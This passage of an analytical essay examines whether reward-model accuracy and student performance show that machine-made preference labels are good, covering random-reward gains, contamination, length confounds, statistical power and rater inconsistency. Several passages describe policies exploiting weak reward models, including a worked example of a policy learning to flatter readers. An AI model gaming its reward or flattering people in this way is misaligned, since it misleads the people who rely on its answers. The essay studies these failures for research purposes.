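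Score spread has no effect on a method that uses only the order of the scores. Best-of-N sampling takes the highest-scoring response, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Frick and colleagues also built their DPO pairs from ranks. Accuracy predicted results best in these two set-ups and less well in reinforcement learning. A high correlation in one set-up is therefore a poor reason to infer label quality from results in another.

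### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some recent reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, by using each to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The two reward models had scored within a percentage point of each other on three accuracy benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside benchmarks the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

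A reward model can pick the better reply for the wrong reason. In one illustration, a person's presentation has gone badly, and the better reply is the more sympathetic one. The model picks it because it has bullet points. A policy trained on verdicts like this can learn to add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, compare the reasons models gave for their verdicts with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, the reasons failed this check in 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

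They then correlated two measures with each policy's average result on eight benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.366 for plain accuracy and 0.947 for the share of pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons were right. The pattern was similar on the other two datasets.

The contrast is less decisive than those numbers suggest. The analysis appears to cover only seven policies, whose reward models all had accuracies between 73% and 76%. Lai and colleagues give exact averages for six, leaving out the one that collapsed. For those six, the correlations work out to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for accuracy with sound reasons. Most of the difference therefore comes from the one collapsed policy, though a collapse is what a developer would want to predict. The benchmarks also used answer keys and model judges instead of human raters.

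In one of the six comparisons, the soundness of the reasons and the student's performance moved in opposite directions. Training Qwen3-14B to give correct verdicts raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5% but lowered the share with sound reasons from 44.5% to 40.1%. Its student improved slightly, from 59.1 to 59.4.

### Answers that a fixed test set leaves out

A reward model that relies on bullet points to judge answers can pass a test in which the better answers happen to have them, then fail once training on its scores changes the policy's answers. Liu and colleagues describe this as a distribution shift.

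The shift can be large. Suppose 1% of the answers in a test set flatter the reader. When exactly one answer in a pair is flattering, people always prefer the other one, but the reward model always prefers the flattering one. On all other pairs, the reward model is right 90% of the time. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one flattering answer, so its accuracy on the test set is 88%. Once the policy flatters in half of its answers, half of all pairs contain exactly one flattering answer, and the same reward model's accuracy is 45%. If the answers are otherwise equally good, a bonus of 4.6β for flattery is enough to raise the share of the policy's answers that flatter from 1% to 50%.

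Whether a policy learns to flatter depends on how long it trains. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on very unlikely answers barely affect training over a limited time, since each update is proportional to the answer's probability. The same labels might therefore lead to flattery only in a longer run.

Razin and colleagues' experiment shows that accuracy on a fixed test set can be misleading even before policy training begins. A reward model trained only on the UltraFeedback dataset was right on 76.2% of pairs from that dataset but on 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. One trained only on the policy's own answers scored 63.0% and 66.0%, respectively. The first model was well ahead on the dataset's pairs, but Razin and colleagues found that reward models of that kind were poor at training policies and prone to exploitation.

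Testing on the policy's starting answers doesn't fully solve the problem. When Wen and colleagues took all the test answers from the model they were about to optimise, the rank correlation with PPO results rose only from 0.61 to 0.65, and the correlation with best-of-N results fell. The PPO correlation rose more when they used pairs in which the better answer was among the best available, probably because training pushes the policy toward such answers.

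As with agreement rates, an average can hide where a reward model is weakest. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained five preference models and tested their combined verdict on 37,614 comparisons, using a language model to supply the reference labels. The error rate was 24.3% overall but 40.6% in the tenth of comparisons on which the five disagreed most. When they trained policies to seek out such disagreement on new prompts, the share of comparisons above the threshold for that top tenth rose from 10% to 34%. This shows that a policy can learn to find these weak spots, but not how often a student would find them in ordinary training, which pursues high scores rather than disagreement.

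Frick and colleagues' results fit this account. A reward model's accuracy on its weakest kinds of prompt had a correlation of 0.80 with its student's rating, and predicted that rating slightly better than its average accuracy did. They suggest that a student can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

### What a student's score measures

Frick and colleagues call a student's performance the "ultimate test" of a reward model, and Lee and colleagues take the same view. The evidence gives this view some support, because an accuracy score doesn't measure spread, lineage or exploitation, which can determine whether training works.

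Wen and colleagues accept the student's performance as the final measure but point out that it can't show whether a fault comes from the reward model or the optimisation. This weakens the argument from transfer, because the same labels can produce a good or poor student depending on the algorithm, starting model or stopping point.

How much a student's score reveals about accuracy follows from the correlation r. If the relationship is roughly linear, learning the score reduces the standard deviation of one's estimate of the accuracy to √(1 − r²) of what it was:

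| Study and method | Reward models | Reference for accuracy | Downstream score | r | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, best-of-16 | 113 | Mostly correctness | Seven benchmarks | 0.87 | 49% |
| Frick and colleagues, DPO | 9 | Human votes | Human votes | 0.77 | 64% |
| Wen and colleagues, best-of-N | 10 (90 pairs) | Another reward model | The same reward model | 0.75 | 66% |
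| Wen and colleagues, PPO | 10 (90 pairs) | Another reward model | The same reward model | 0.64 | 77% |
| Lai and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 7 | Human preferences | Eight benchmarks | 0.37 | 93% |

Only the DPO experiment used human judgment to measure both label accuracy and the students' performance. If the correlation it found is right, knowing a student's score removes about a third of the uncertainty about how often its labeller agrees with people.

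Even a strong correlation weakens when the candidates are similar. If the 113 reward models had varied only a quarter as much in accuracy, with everything else the same, their correlation of 0.87 would have been about 0.40. A team deciding whether a machine labeller is as good as its human labellers is usually comparing labels of similar accuracy, which is when a student's score is least useful for telling which set is more accurate.

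## Gains that do not come from what the labels say

The argument from transfer assumes that a student did well because of its labels. To test this, researchers can train a second student in exactly the same way on sham labels, such as coin flips. If that student also improves, something other than the content of the labels caused part of the gain. A *confound* here means any cause of a student's gain that would remain if sham labels replaced the real ones. The gain then splits as follows:

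gain over the baseline = (sham student − baseline) + (real student − sham student)

The sham student's lead over the baseline comes from confounds, so only the real student's lead over the sham student is evidence about the labels. A study without a sham student can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the confounds.

*TR-ICRL* (2026) gives a small example without training. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, received messages in its prompt saying whether its earlier attempts were right. Even false messages improved its performance over the plain model's, though less than accurate ones did. One suggested reason is that being told it had failed made the model reconsider on hard questions, where it was usually wrong anyway.

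### What the student already knew

The clearest measurements come from mathematics. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program compares an answer's final result with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. These rewards record correctness rather than human preference, but experiments in this setting show how much a student can gain from rewards that carry no information. That is a reason to run the same control on preference labels.

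In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on the 500 problems of the MATH-500 benchmark. Training with correct rewards raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, while training with rewards assigned by coin flip raised it by 21.4 points, nearly three quarters as much.

Much of this gain was available without any training. Shao and colleagues raised the untrained model's accuracy by 15 points just by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a companion web page, they describe an irrelevant prompt that did even better:

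| Change to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None (default prompt) | 49.4% |
| Answers forced to begin with Python | 64.4% |
| Irrelevant prompt | 68.8% |
| Training with random rewards | 70.8% |
| Training with rewards for wrong answers | 73.5% |
| Training with correct rewards | 78.5% |

Training with random rewards therefore scores only two points higher than using a meaningless prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt, a baseline that requires no further training.

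The Python prompt works because this model is more accurate when it solves problems by writing code, although it can't run the code and has to predict the output. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, and it was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 96%. Questions on which the model switched from words to code accounted for 58% of the improvement, averaged over the reward rules that Shao and colleagues tried. Code doesn't explain all of the improvement, because rewards for wrong answers still helped on MATH-500 when the researchers withheld them from any answer that contained code.

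Models from other families mostly lacked this habit or used code badly. When Shao and colleagues forced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to begin with Python, its accuracy fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. Random rewards left the Llama and OLMo models about the same or made them worse, while correct rewards clearly improved OLMo2-7B.

### Three explanations for the random-reward gain

It is not obvious how random rewards can teach a model anything. Shao and colleagues used GRPO, which makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for a group of answers to the same question, and less likely if it is below. Random rewards are as likely to raise an answer's probability as to lower it, so the changes should cancel out on average.

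Shao and colleagues think that *clipping* upsets this balance. Clipping limits how far one round of training can change a word's probability. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.80 can rise to 0.96, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Over many rounds, this could favour whatever the model already tended to write. When they turned clipping off, random rewards gave no reliable gain, though performance in individual runs still rose or fell by chance. They revised the paper in February 2026 to present clipping as the explanation, and they add that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

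Another possible cause is *contamination*, meaning that the benchmark's problems were in the model's original training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, and correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On a newer benchmark it reproduced none. Wu and colleagues then trained the model on freshly generated arithmetic. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made it worse.

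That result fits contamination, but the new problems were bare numerical expressions, and habits that help with competition problems may not help with those. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, therefore looked for signs of recall inside the model. As the Qwen model was trained with rewards for wrong answers, the MATH-500 answers became more predictable to it, while the full text of question and answer became less so. In Llama, both became less predictable. Yan and colleagues traced the recall to a few of the Qwen model's middle layers, and they could raise or lower its accuracy by strengthening or weakening certain neurons there. However, their analysis assumes part of what they wanted to show, because it treats every question that went from wrong to right as leaked.

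In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that neither clipping nor contamination explains the gains. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of the words. Random rewards often improved the model when clipping was off and sometimes hurt it when clipping was on. Shao and colleagues found roughly the opposite. The two teams used different prompts, and this model is very sensitive to prompts.

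Chen and colleagues think that the model's strength is what matters. Suppose it writes 16 answers to a question and n of them are right. Correct rewards then push the right answers up by a total of

n(16 − n) / 16

before rescaling. This is 4 if half the answers are right and 1.75 if 14 are. Random rewards lose all of that push on average, so a model that is usually right has less to lose. This could explain why random rewards do less harm to strong models. It can't by itself explain an improvement, because the average push toward right answers is zero for every value of n.

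They also found gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training on random rewards, before its training broke down. But Chen and colleagues note that both the stronger model and the original Llama model show contamination on MATH-500, so the result doesn't rule it out.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that contamination isn't the only cause. They took copies of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training and trained them on newly generated word problems, whose answers can't have leaked. A copy from the end of general training gained an average of 79.5 points from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones. A slightly later copy, saved after the developers had begun to add more task-focused data, gained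 an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. Four of the eight runs produced that gain, rising from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%. Across the twelve copies from this later phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

Mao and colleagues also trained both copies on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. When the later copy had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points and the earlier copy gained 2.9. Since both trained on the same answers, the accuracy of those answers, which Chen and colleagues emphasise, can't explain the difference. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run passed 23%.

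Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, consider the mechanism an open question. Which explanation is right matters less for the argument from transfer, because in all of them the student improves by drawing on what it had already learned. Rewards set by a coin flip are independent of the answer, so the improvement can't have come from information in them.

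### What remains after a random-reward control

Comparing the real student with one trained on random rewards removes this confound, provided both start from the same saved model and the researchers repeat the random-reward run several times. They can't safely reuse another study's control, since two copies of OLMo-2 from neighbouring points in its training responded so differently. Gupta and Joshi also recommend testing more than one model family and using benchmarks newer than the model. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

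How much more correct rewards help than random ones depends on the student model and the benchmark. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards added 7.7 points more than random ones on MATH-500 and 5.1 points more on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the model, correct rewards had a clear advantage over the other reward rules, which changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points. For OLMo2-7B on MATH-500, nearly all of the gain from correct rewards remains after subtracting the gain from random ones.

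The 7.7-point difference between the two students' gains is only a rough measure of what correct rewards taught, and may understate it. Under correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B at first wrote more code, then gradually less as its reasoning in words improved, so its 29.1-point gain probably doesn't include the same 21.4 points that random rewards produced.

The nearest equivalent for preference labels comes from Devanathan and colleagues, who trained students on labels assigned by coin flip. The students' scores were too noisy to determine how large the confound is.

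### The quality of the answers being labelled

A student learns from the text of the answers as well as from the labels, and how much it can gain depends on how good it was to begin with.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested the effect of the starting point. They fine-tuned several open models on a tenth of a common set of user prompts, with example answers written by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. For each remaining prompt, GPT-4 or Claude picked the better of two answers, one from GPT-3.5 and one from the fine-tuned model. The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models on these choices with DPO.

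Preference training raised most models' win rates by more than 10 points over fine-tuning alone, but this gain may not be good evidence for the labels. When Sharma and colleagues had the labeller, GPT-4, write the example answers as well, models that were only fine-tuned on those answers did as well as or better than models trained on its preferences. Adding preference training after fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers brought little or no further gain. The results with Claude were similar.

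The same model, with the same prompt, labelled the training pairs and judged the final answers. This should have favoured preference training, but plain fine-tuning did about as well.

This doesn't strictly demonstrate a confound, because Sharma and colleagues didn't train a student on sham labels. GPT-4's choices may well have caused the improvement when the starting model was weak. But the experiment shows that the same labeller can appear to add more than 10 points or almost nothing, depending on who wrote the example answers. A large gain over a weak SFT baseline is therefore a poor measure of label quality.

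The student itself made a bigger difference than the source of the answers. Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference data of two models, so that each learned from pairs containing the other's answers:

| Student | Win rate, pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Win rate, pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the pairs moved the win rate by 2.6 points, about one standard error of the difference, while changing the student moved it by 23.5 points.

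Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their conclusion to human feedback. People may write worse example answers than they would choose from a pair, which would leave preference training more room to improve the model. As a control, they fine-tuned on the best answers available, so that preference training would not benefit from a weak starting point. In their experiments, it then added little or nothing.

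Good answers aren't always necessary, however. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes preference training on pairs in which both answers were weak. The student was the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, and in the best version a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, wrote all the chosen answers. The student scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official Tülu 3 model, whose developers used much stronger models to produce its preference data. In another version, chosen answers from a small Llama model raised the student's score on school mathematics by 5.5 points, although the Llama model was worse at the task than the student.

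The proposed explanation is that the student learns from the difference in quality within a pair. If the chosen answer is a little better than the rejected one, the student can move in the direction of that difference and produce answers better than both.

The labels in this experiment favoured the better answer on average, so they were not sham labels. But they were *source labels*, meaning that they depended on which model had written each answer, and no labeller had to compare the two. If people prefer the stronger model's answer in 75% of pairs (an invented figure), source labels agree with people 75% of the time without any labeller reading the answers. A student's success on such pairs is therefore evidence that one model was better than the other, but not that any labeller can judge individual answers.

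The same problem affects pairs like those of Sharma and colleagues, in which one answer always came from the example writer and the other from the student. GPT-4 could have agreed with people fairly often by recognising the stronger writer. To rule this out, researchers can keep the pairs fixed and train separate students on the labeller's choices, on labels that always favour the stronger model's answer, and on random labels. If the first student beat the second, its lead would have to come from the pairs in which the labeller preferred the weaker model's answer. Alternatively, researchers can draw both answers from the same model, so that labels can't be based on which model wrote the answer.

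### Style and length that raters reward

Training can also change the style of answers. The increase in code under random rewards was a change of style that happened to make Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers more accurate. Human evaluators might prefer a style that spreads in the same way, even if the content is no better.

Whether a gain from style is a confound depends on where the student got the style. If students also write longer answers after training on labels assigned by coin flip, the training procedure causes the extra length, and any votes gained from it are a confound. If only the student trained on real labels writes longer answers, the gain comes from the labels, but it may reflect a systematic error in favour of length.

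Lee and colleagues trained no student on sham labels, so their length correction can't show whether the students learned from the labels to write longer summaries.

Two control students would help to separate these causes, one trained on coin flips and one on labels that always favour the longer answer. With invented win rates over the SFT baseline, the results might look like this:

| Labels | Win rate over the baseline |
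|---|---|
| Coin flips | 56% |
| Always the longer answer | 64% |
| Machine-made preferences | 71% |

Of the 21-point lead over an even split, 6 points would appear whatever the labels were. A preference for length alone could account for up to 8 more, leaving about 7 that would need another explanation. This breakdown is approximate because a student trained only on length would probably write even longer answers than the one trained on machine-made preferences.

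Length is the easiest feature of style to measure, but evaluators may also respond to headings, confident wording or a friendly opening. Researchers can control for several of these at once by having another model rewrite every answer in the same plain style before evaluation. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar study of a policy trained on a reward model that scored individual reasoning steps. When the researchers rephrased the policy's answers, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared.

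That study measured a reward model's scores, so the share could be quite different for human ratings. Rewriting can also change the content, for example by correcting a mistake or dropping a useful detail, so researchers need to check for this before attributing the whole drop to style.

Removing style isn't always right, either. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may prefer long, detailed answers even if they wouldn't make the effort to write them, and that this could be part of why human feedback improves on human-written examples. If people do want the extra detail, a label that favours the longer answer agrees with human judgment, and controlling for length removes some of the agreement it was meant to isolate. To test whether people want the detail or just the length, researchers could ask them to compare a long answer with a shorter version that keeps all of its information.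 If they still prefer the long one, they are responding to length itself.

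## Ceiling effects and results that show no difference

Many claims for machine-made labels are based on a tie, such as the 50–50 split between Lee and colleagues' two student models for summarization. A tie can mean that the two sets of labels were equally good, but it can also appear because the experiment was too small to detect a difference or because a ceiling kept better labels from producing a better result. A ceiling can happen when the student can't improve further, the benchmark is too easy, raters can't tell good answers apart, or human labels are too inconsistent to show that one labeller is better.

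### What a non-significant difference means

Lee and colleagues describe the two students as "equally preferred", but they explain in a footnote that the win rate was not significantly different from 50%, which is a weaker claim. A significance test measures how surprising the ratings would be if the students were equally good. Unsurprising ratings may mean that the students are equally good, or that there were too few ratings to reveal a difference.

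The number of ratings needed depends on the size of the difference and on *statistical power*, the probability of detecting it. For win rates p₁ and p₂ over a baseline, at the usual 5% significance level and with 80% power,

ratings per student = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The large labeller's student beat the baseline 71% of the time, and the small labeller's student did so 68% of the time. Detecting that difference takes about 3,700 independent ratings per student. Lee and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07, which is roughly what 1,500 ratings per student would give. An experiment of that size fails to detect a real 3-point difference 57% of the time.

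Suppose good labels would produce students that perform equally well, and poor labels would produce this 3-point gap. A non-significant result then has probability 0.95 if the labels are good and 0.57 if they are poor, so it raises a 50% belief that the labels are good to only 63%. With 3,700 ratings per student, a non-significant result would raise that belief to 83%.

The number of ratings needed is higher than 3,700, because three people rated each set of answers and their ratings were not independent. Given how consistent Lee and colleagues' raters were, three ratings of one post carry about as much information as one and a half independent ratings. Getting the equivalent of 3,700 independent ratings would therefore take roughly 2,400 posts, while the whole study used about 2,000 sets of answers across all its tasks.

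Researchers who want to show that two students are equal need an *equivalence test*. They choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore, and then test whether they can rule out a difference at least that large in each direction. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely within the margin. The allowance ε in Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test is a similar margin, but it applies in only one direction.

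If 1,500 independent ratings split evenly, the 90% interval for the win rate runs from 47.9% to 52.1%. That is narrow enough to show equivalence within a margin of 5 points, but not within 2. Lee and colleagues' length-corrected win rate on summaries was 47%. With the same number of ratings, its interval would run from 44.9% to 49.1%, which extends just past the 5-point margin. Showing with 80% power that two students are within 3 points of an even split takes about 2,400 independent ratings in a direct comparison.

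Passing such a test would establish only that the students are about equal. In Lee and colleagues' experiment and with the simulated walkers, students trained on clearly different labels performed almost equally well, so a margin that seems strict for students can allow a large difference between their labels.

### Students that can't improve further

A student's size, starting point and drift penalty limit how good it can become. If mediocre labels are enough to bring it to that limit, better labels won't improve it further. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter student's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, and a 6.7-billion-parameter student's roughly 70% of the time. The larger student also had a larger reward model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the student's limit, but it suggests that human labels can support better summaries than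 the smaller system produced.

In Lee and colleagues' study, the large and small labellers' students both won 59% of the time after correcting for length. The reward models or the training probably kept them from doing better, rather than a limit on the student model. All the students were versions of the same small model, and one won 65% after the same correction when the small labeller scored summaries directly instead of through a reward model.

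### Benchmarks with too few hard questions

A benchmark separates two models only through questions that one answers correctly and the other doesn't. *Physics* (2025), a set of university-level problems, now lists results for models from 2026. On its 602 text-only test questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 90.4% and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 88.2%. They missed about 58 and 71 questions, respectively, and the 2.2-point gap is only slightly larger than its standard error of 1.8 points.

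The same two models perform very differently on harder problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. With web search and the ability to run code, Astra solved 49 and DeepSeek solved 27. Someone who saw only the first benchmark might have concluded that the models were about equally good at physics.

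The strongest models are also close to the ceiling of the harder benchmark. In a single run without web search, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46 of the 50 problems, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 98% for each model's accuracy. The practical maximum may be 49, because no model solved the remaining problem, which Chandra and colleagues admit involves some play on the terms in the prompt.

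### Raters who can't tell good answers apart

Human evaluation can also reach a ceiling. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, two researchers agreed on about 80% of the easiest comparisons, which were between a supervised model's summary and the poster's own. They agreed on about 65% of the hardest, which were between two summaries from the same policy after reinforcement learning. When they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed on about 95%. Some of the differences were therefore probably real but hard to spot, although people can also talk each other into agreeing.

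Lee and colleagues' evaluators ranked summaries without ties, so a rater who saw no difference had to guess. If raters guess on a share t of the pairs and prefer student A in a share w of the rest, then

A's win rate = t/2 + (1 − t)w

If raters find 60% of pairs equally good (t = 0.6) and guess on those, and prefer A in 60% of the rest (w = 0.6), A wins 54% of the time. Like random label errors, the guesses shrink A's lead over an even split, from 10 points to 4, so detecting it takes about six times as many ratings. Allowing ties would at least show how many pairs raters found equally good.

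Automatic measures can lose their usefulness in the same way. ROUGE scores a summary by how much of its wording overlaps with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues found that it matched their labellers' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50%, no better than chance, for summaries from a model trained on human feedback. Comparing two such student models by ROUGE could easily have produced a tie.

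### How often a perfect labeller agrees with one person

Inconsistent human labels limit the agreement rate itself. Suppose that each person picks the answer most people would prefer with probability a, and that different people's departures from the majority are independent. Two people agree when both side with the majority or both depart from it:

agreement between two people = a² + (1 − a)²

If two people agree on 75% of pairs, a is 0.85. A perfect labeller, which always picks the majority's answer, therefore agrees with any one person on only 85% of pairs. A labeller that picks the majority's answer with probability m agrees with one person at a rate of ma + (1 − m)(1 − a):

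| Labeller picks the majority's answer | Labeller agrees with one person |
|---|---|
| 100% | 85% |
| 95% | 82% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 85% (same as a person) | 75% |
| 80% | 71% |

A 10-point improvement in the labeller shows up as only 7 points, and a labeller that always agrees with the majority still appears to be wrong on about one pair in seven.

The calculation assumes that people are equally likely to disagree with the majority on every pair. They could also reach 75% agreement by being unanimous on half of the pairs and evenly split on the other half. No labeller could then agree with one person more than 75% of the time, because the split pairs have no majority label.

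If two people agree on 75% of pairs overall, the ceiling for a perfect labeller, which always picks the majority's choice, is between 75% and about 85% agreement with one person. The range depends on the majority's lead on each pair, s, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. Two people agree on a pair with probability (1 + s²)/2, and a perfect labeller agrees with one of them with probability (1 + s)/2. Since two people agree on 75% of pairs, the average of s² is 0.5, and the average of s can be anything from 0.5 to 0.71. The ceiling is lowest when people are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and highest when the majority's lead is the same on every pair.

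Collecting several labels per pair helps to show whether disagreement comes mainly from independent errors or from evenly split pairs. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. If their errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, a majority vote of three labellers should have raised agreement with a researcher from 72% to 78%. If disagreement came only from evenly split pairs, a majority vote shouldn't have raised agreement at all. The actual figure was 77%, close to the prediction for independent errors, though it comes from the subset of pairs that had enough labels.

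### Whether 78% is above the human level

Lee and colleagues compare their large labeller's 78.0% agreement rate with a human rate of 73–77% and conclude that the labeller performs well in absolute terms. That human range combines two different measures from Stiennon and colleagues' study, in which labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points) and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (standard error 4 points).

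The 78.0% covers only high-confidence pairs, but the two human figures do not. Lee and colleagues kept only pairs with one of the two most confident ratings in either direction on a nine-point scale. Stiennon and colleagues dropped only the pairs on which either person was indifferent, and used only summaries from one supervised model. People probably also agree more often on high-confidence pairs, so 73–77% is too low a standard for judging the 78.0%.

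Stiennon and colleagues' quality checks suggest a fairer comparison. For each labeller, they set a confidence cut-off above which they expected the labels to match the researchers' choices 80% of the time. If Lee and colleagues' cut-off was about as strict, the large labeller was slightly below the human level, not slightly above it. But the two cut-offs differ, so it remains uncertain which was higher.

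If people agree with each other 80% of the time, the ceiling for a perfect labeller would be between 80% and 89%, so the large labeller had between 2 and 11 points left to gain. The small labeller, at 62.7%, was far below any plausible ceiling. Inconsistent human labels could hide the difference between the large labeller and a perfect one, but they can't explain why the students of the large and small labellers performed almost equally well.

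### Items with more than one reasonable rating

Although the discussion so far has assumed that each person has one opinion about each item, a person can think that two ratings are both reasonable, perhaps because the instructions don't define "toxic" precisely. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*. It distinguishes a *forced choice*, where a rater must give one answer, from a *response set*, where the rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply.

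A forced choice loses information because it doesn't record whether a rater would also have accepted another answer. Suppose that 60% of people call a comment toxic and 40% call it not toxic. Each person may accept only the answer they chose. Or 40% may accept only "toxic", 20% only "not toxic", and 40% may accept both and choose at random. Both cases produce the same forced choices, but "toxic" is a reasonable answer to 60% of people in the first and 80% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can recover the sets of answers raters consider reasonable from forced choices only if the task tells raters what to do when several answers seem right.

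A person and a model labeller can agree that two answers are equally good and still choose different ones. Suppose the answers are equally good in 40% of pairs, and that in those pairs people choose at random while the labeller always picks the more detailed answer. Even if the labeller matches people on every other pair, its agreement rate is 80%.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The judge that looked best on forced choices performed up to 31% worse in later use than the judge they selected with response sets. In an earlier version of the toxicity test, forced choice ranked the best of eight judges seventh. These results partly depend on an assumption about how often humans would accept a second answer, because the researchers had no human response sets for these datasets. They estimated this rate for the models and varied the human rate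 over the same range.

Researchers can fix this with fairly little extra work by adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option, or by collecting both kinds of rating for a small sample. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, collecting both kinds for 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item.

### People who contradict themselves

A person may also have no settled opinion to record. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had scored the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of scored chatbot replies, one person scored the same greeting in reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Of 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, each pair scored by one person, 20% had scores that differed by 15 points or more.

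They examined 44 of these contradictions in which the prompt, the reply and the model were the same. They classified 25 as *non-attitudes*, where a person gives a rating without having a preference, and 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one person gave a score of 87 and later 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

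Wording also affected the ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts with the same meaning but different phrasing. The same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

The more consistent half of the raters rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency makes harm ratings more permissive. But a person who gives nearly every prompt 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so consistency may partly measure strictness. Removing inconsistent raters could then leave a stricter group whose ratings are no closer to what people really prefer.

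Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and they didn't test whether removing inconsistent raters improves a reward model. Their results come from numerical scores, and people's choices between two summaries may be more stable. But where people do answer arbitrarily, their labels are close to sham labels, and matching them doesn't show that a machine labeller has any skill.

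Preferences can also change for reasons outside the answers. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which priming people with different beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which of its actions they preferred. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) documents that model judges can also be inconsistent in their own ratings.

### When the human answer is wrong

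A labeller can also fall short of full agreement with a person because the person is wrong. Chandra and colleagues graded models against solutions from the specialists who had contributed the physics problems, and at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong. They then consulted the specialists and found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the specialists corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case.

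Before the corrections, agreement with the experts understated Astra's accuracy. If experts are right on 90% of problems, a model that is always right agrees with them on only 90%, while one that shares all their mistakes agrees on 100%. Once a labeller is more accurate than the experts who check it, further improvement may not raise its agreement rate.

The check on the specialists' solutions started from disagreements, so it would have missed any error that Astra and a specialist shared. But the specialists could resolve the disagreements by redoing the calculations. There is no calculation to redo for two summaries of a Reddit post, so when a person and a labeller prefer different ones, the disagreement alone can't show which of them made the mistake.

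## When the evaluator shares the labeller's preferences

The argument from transfer needs a measure of success that reflects human judgment. Many studies use a model judge instead. If the judge shares the labeller's preferences, it will give a student higher scores for having learned them, whether or not people share them.

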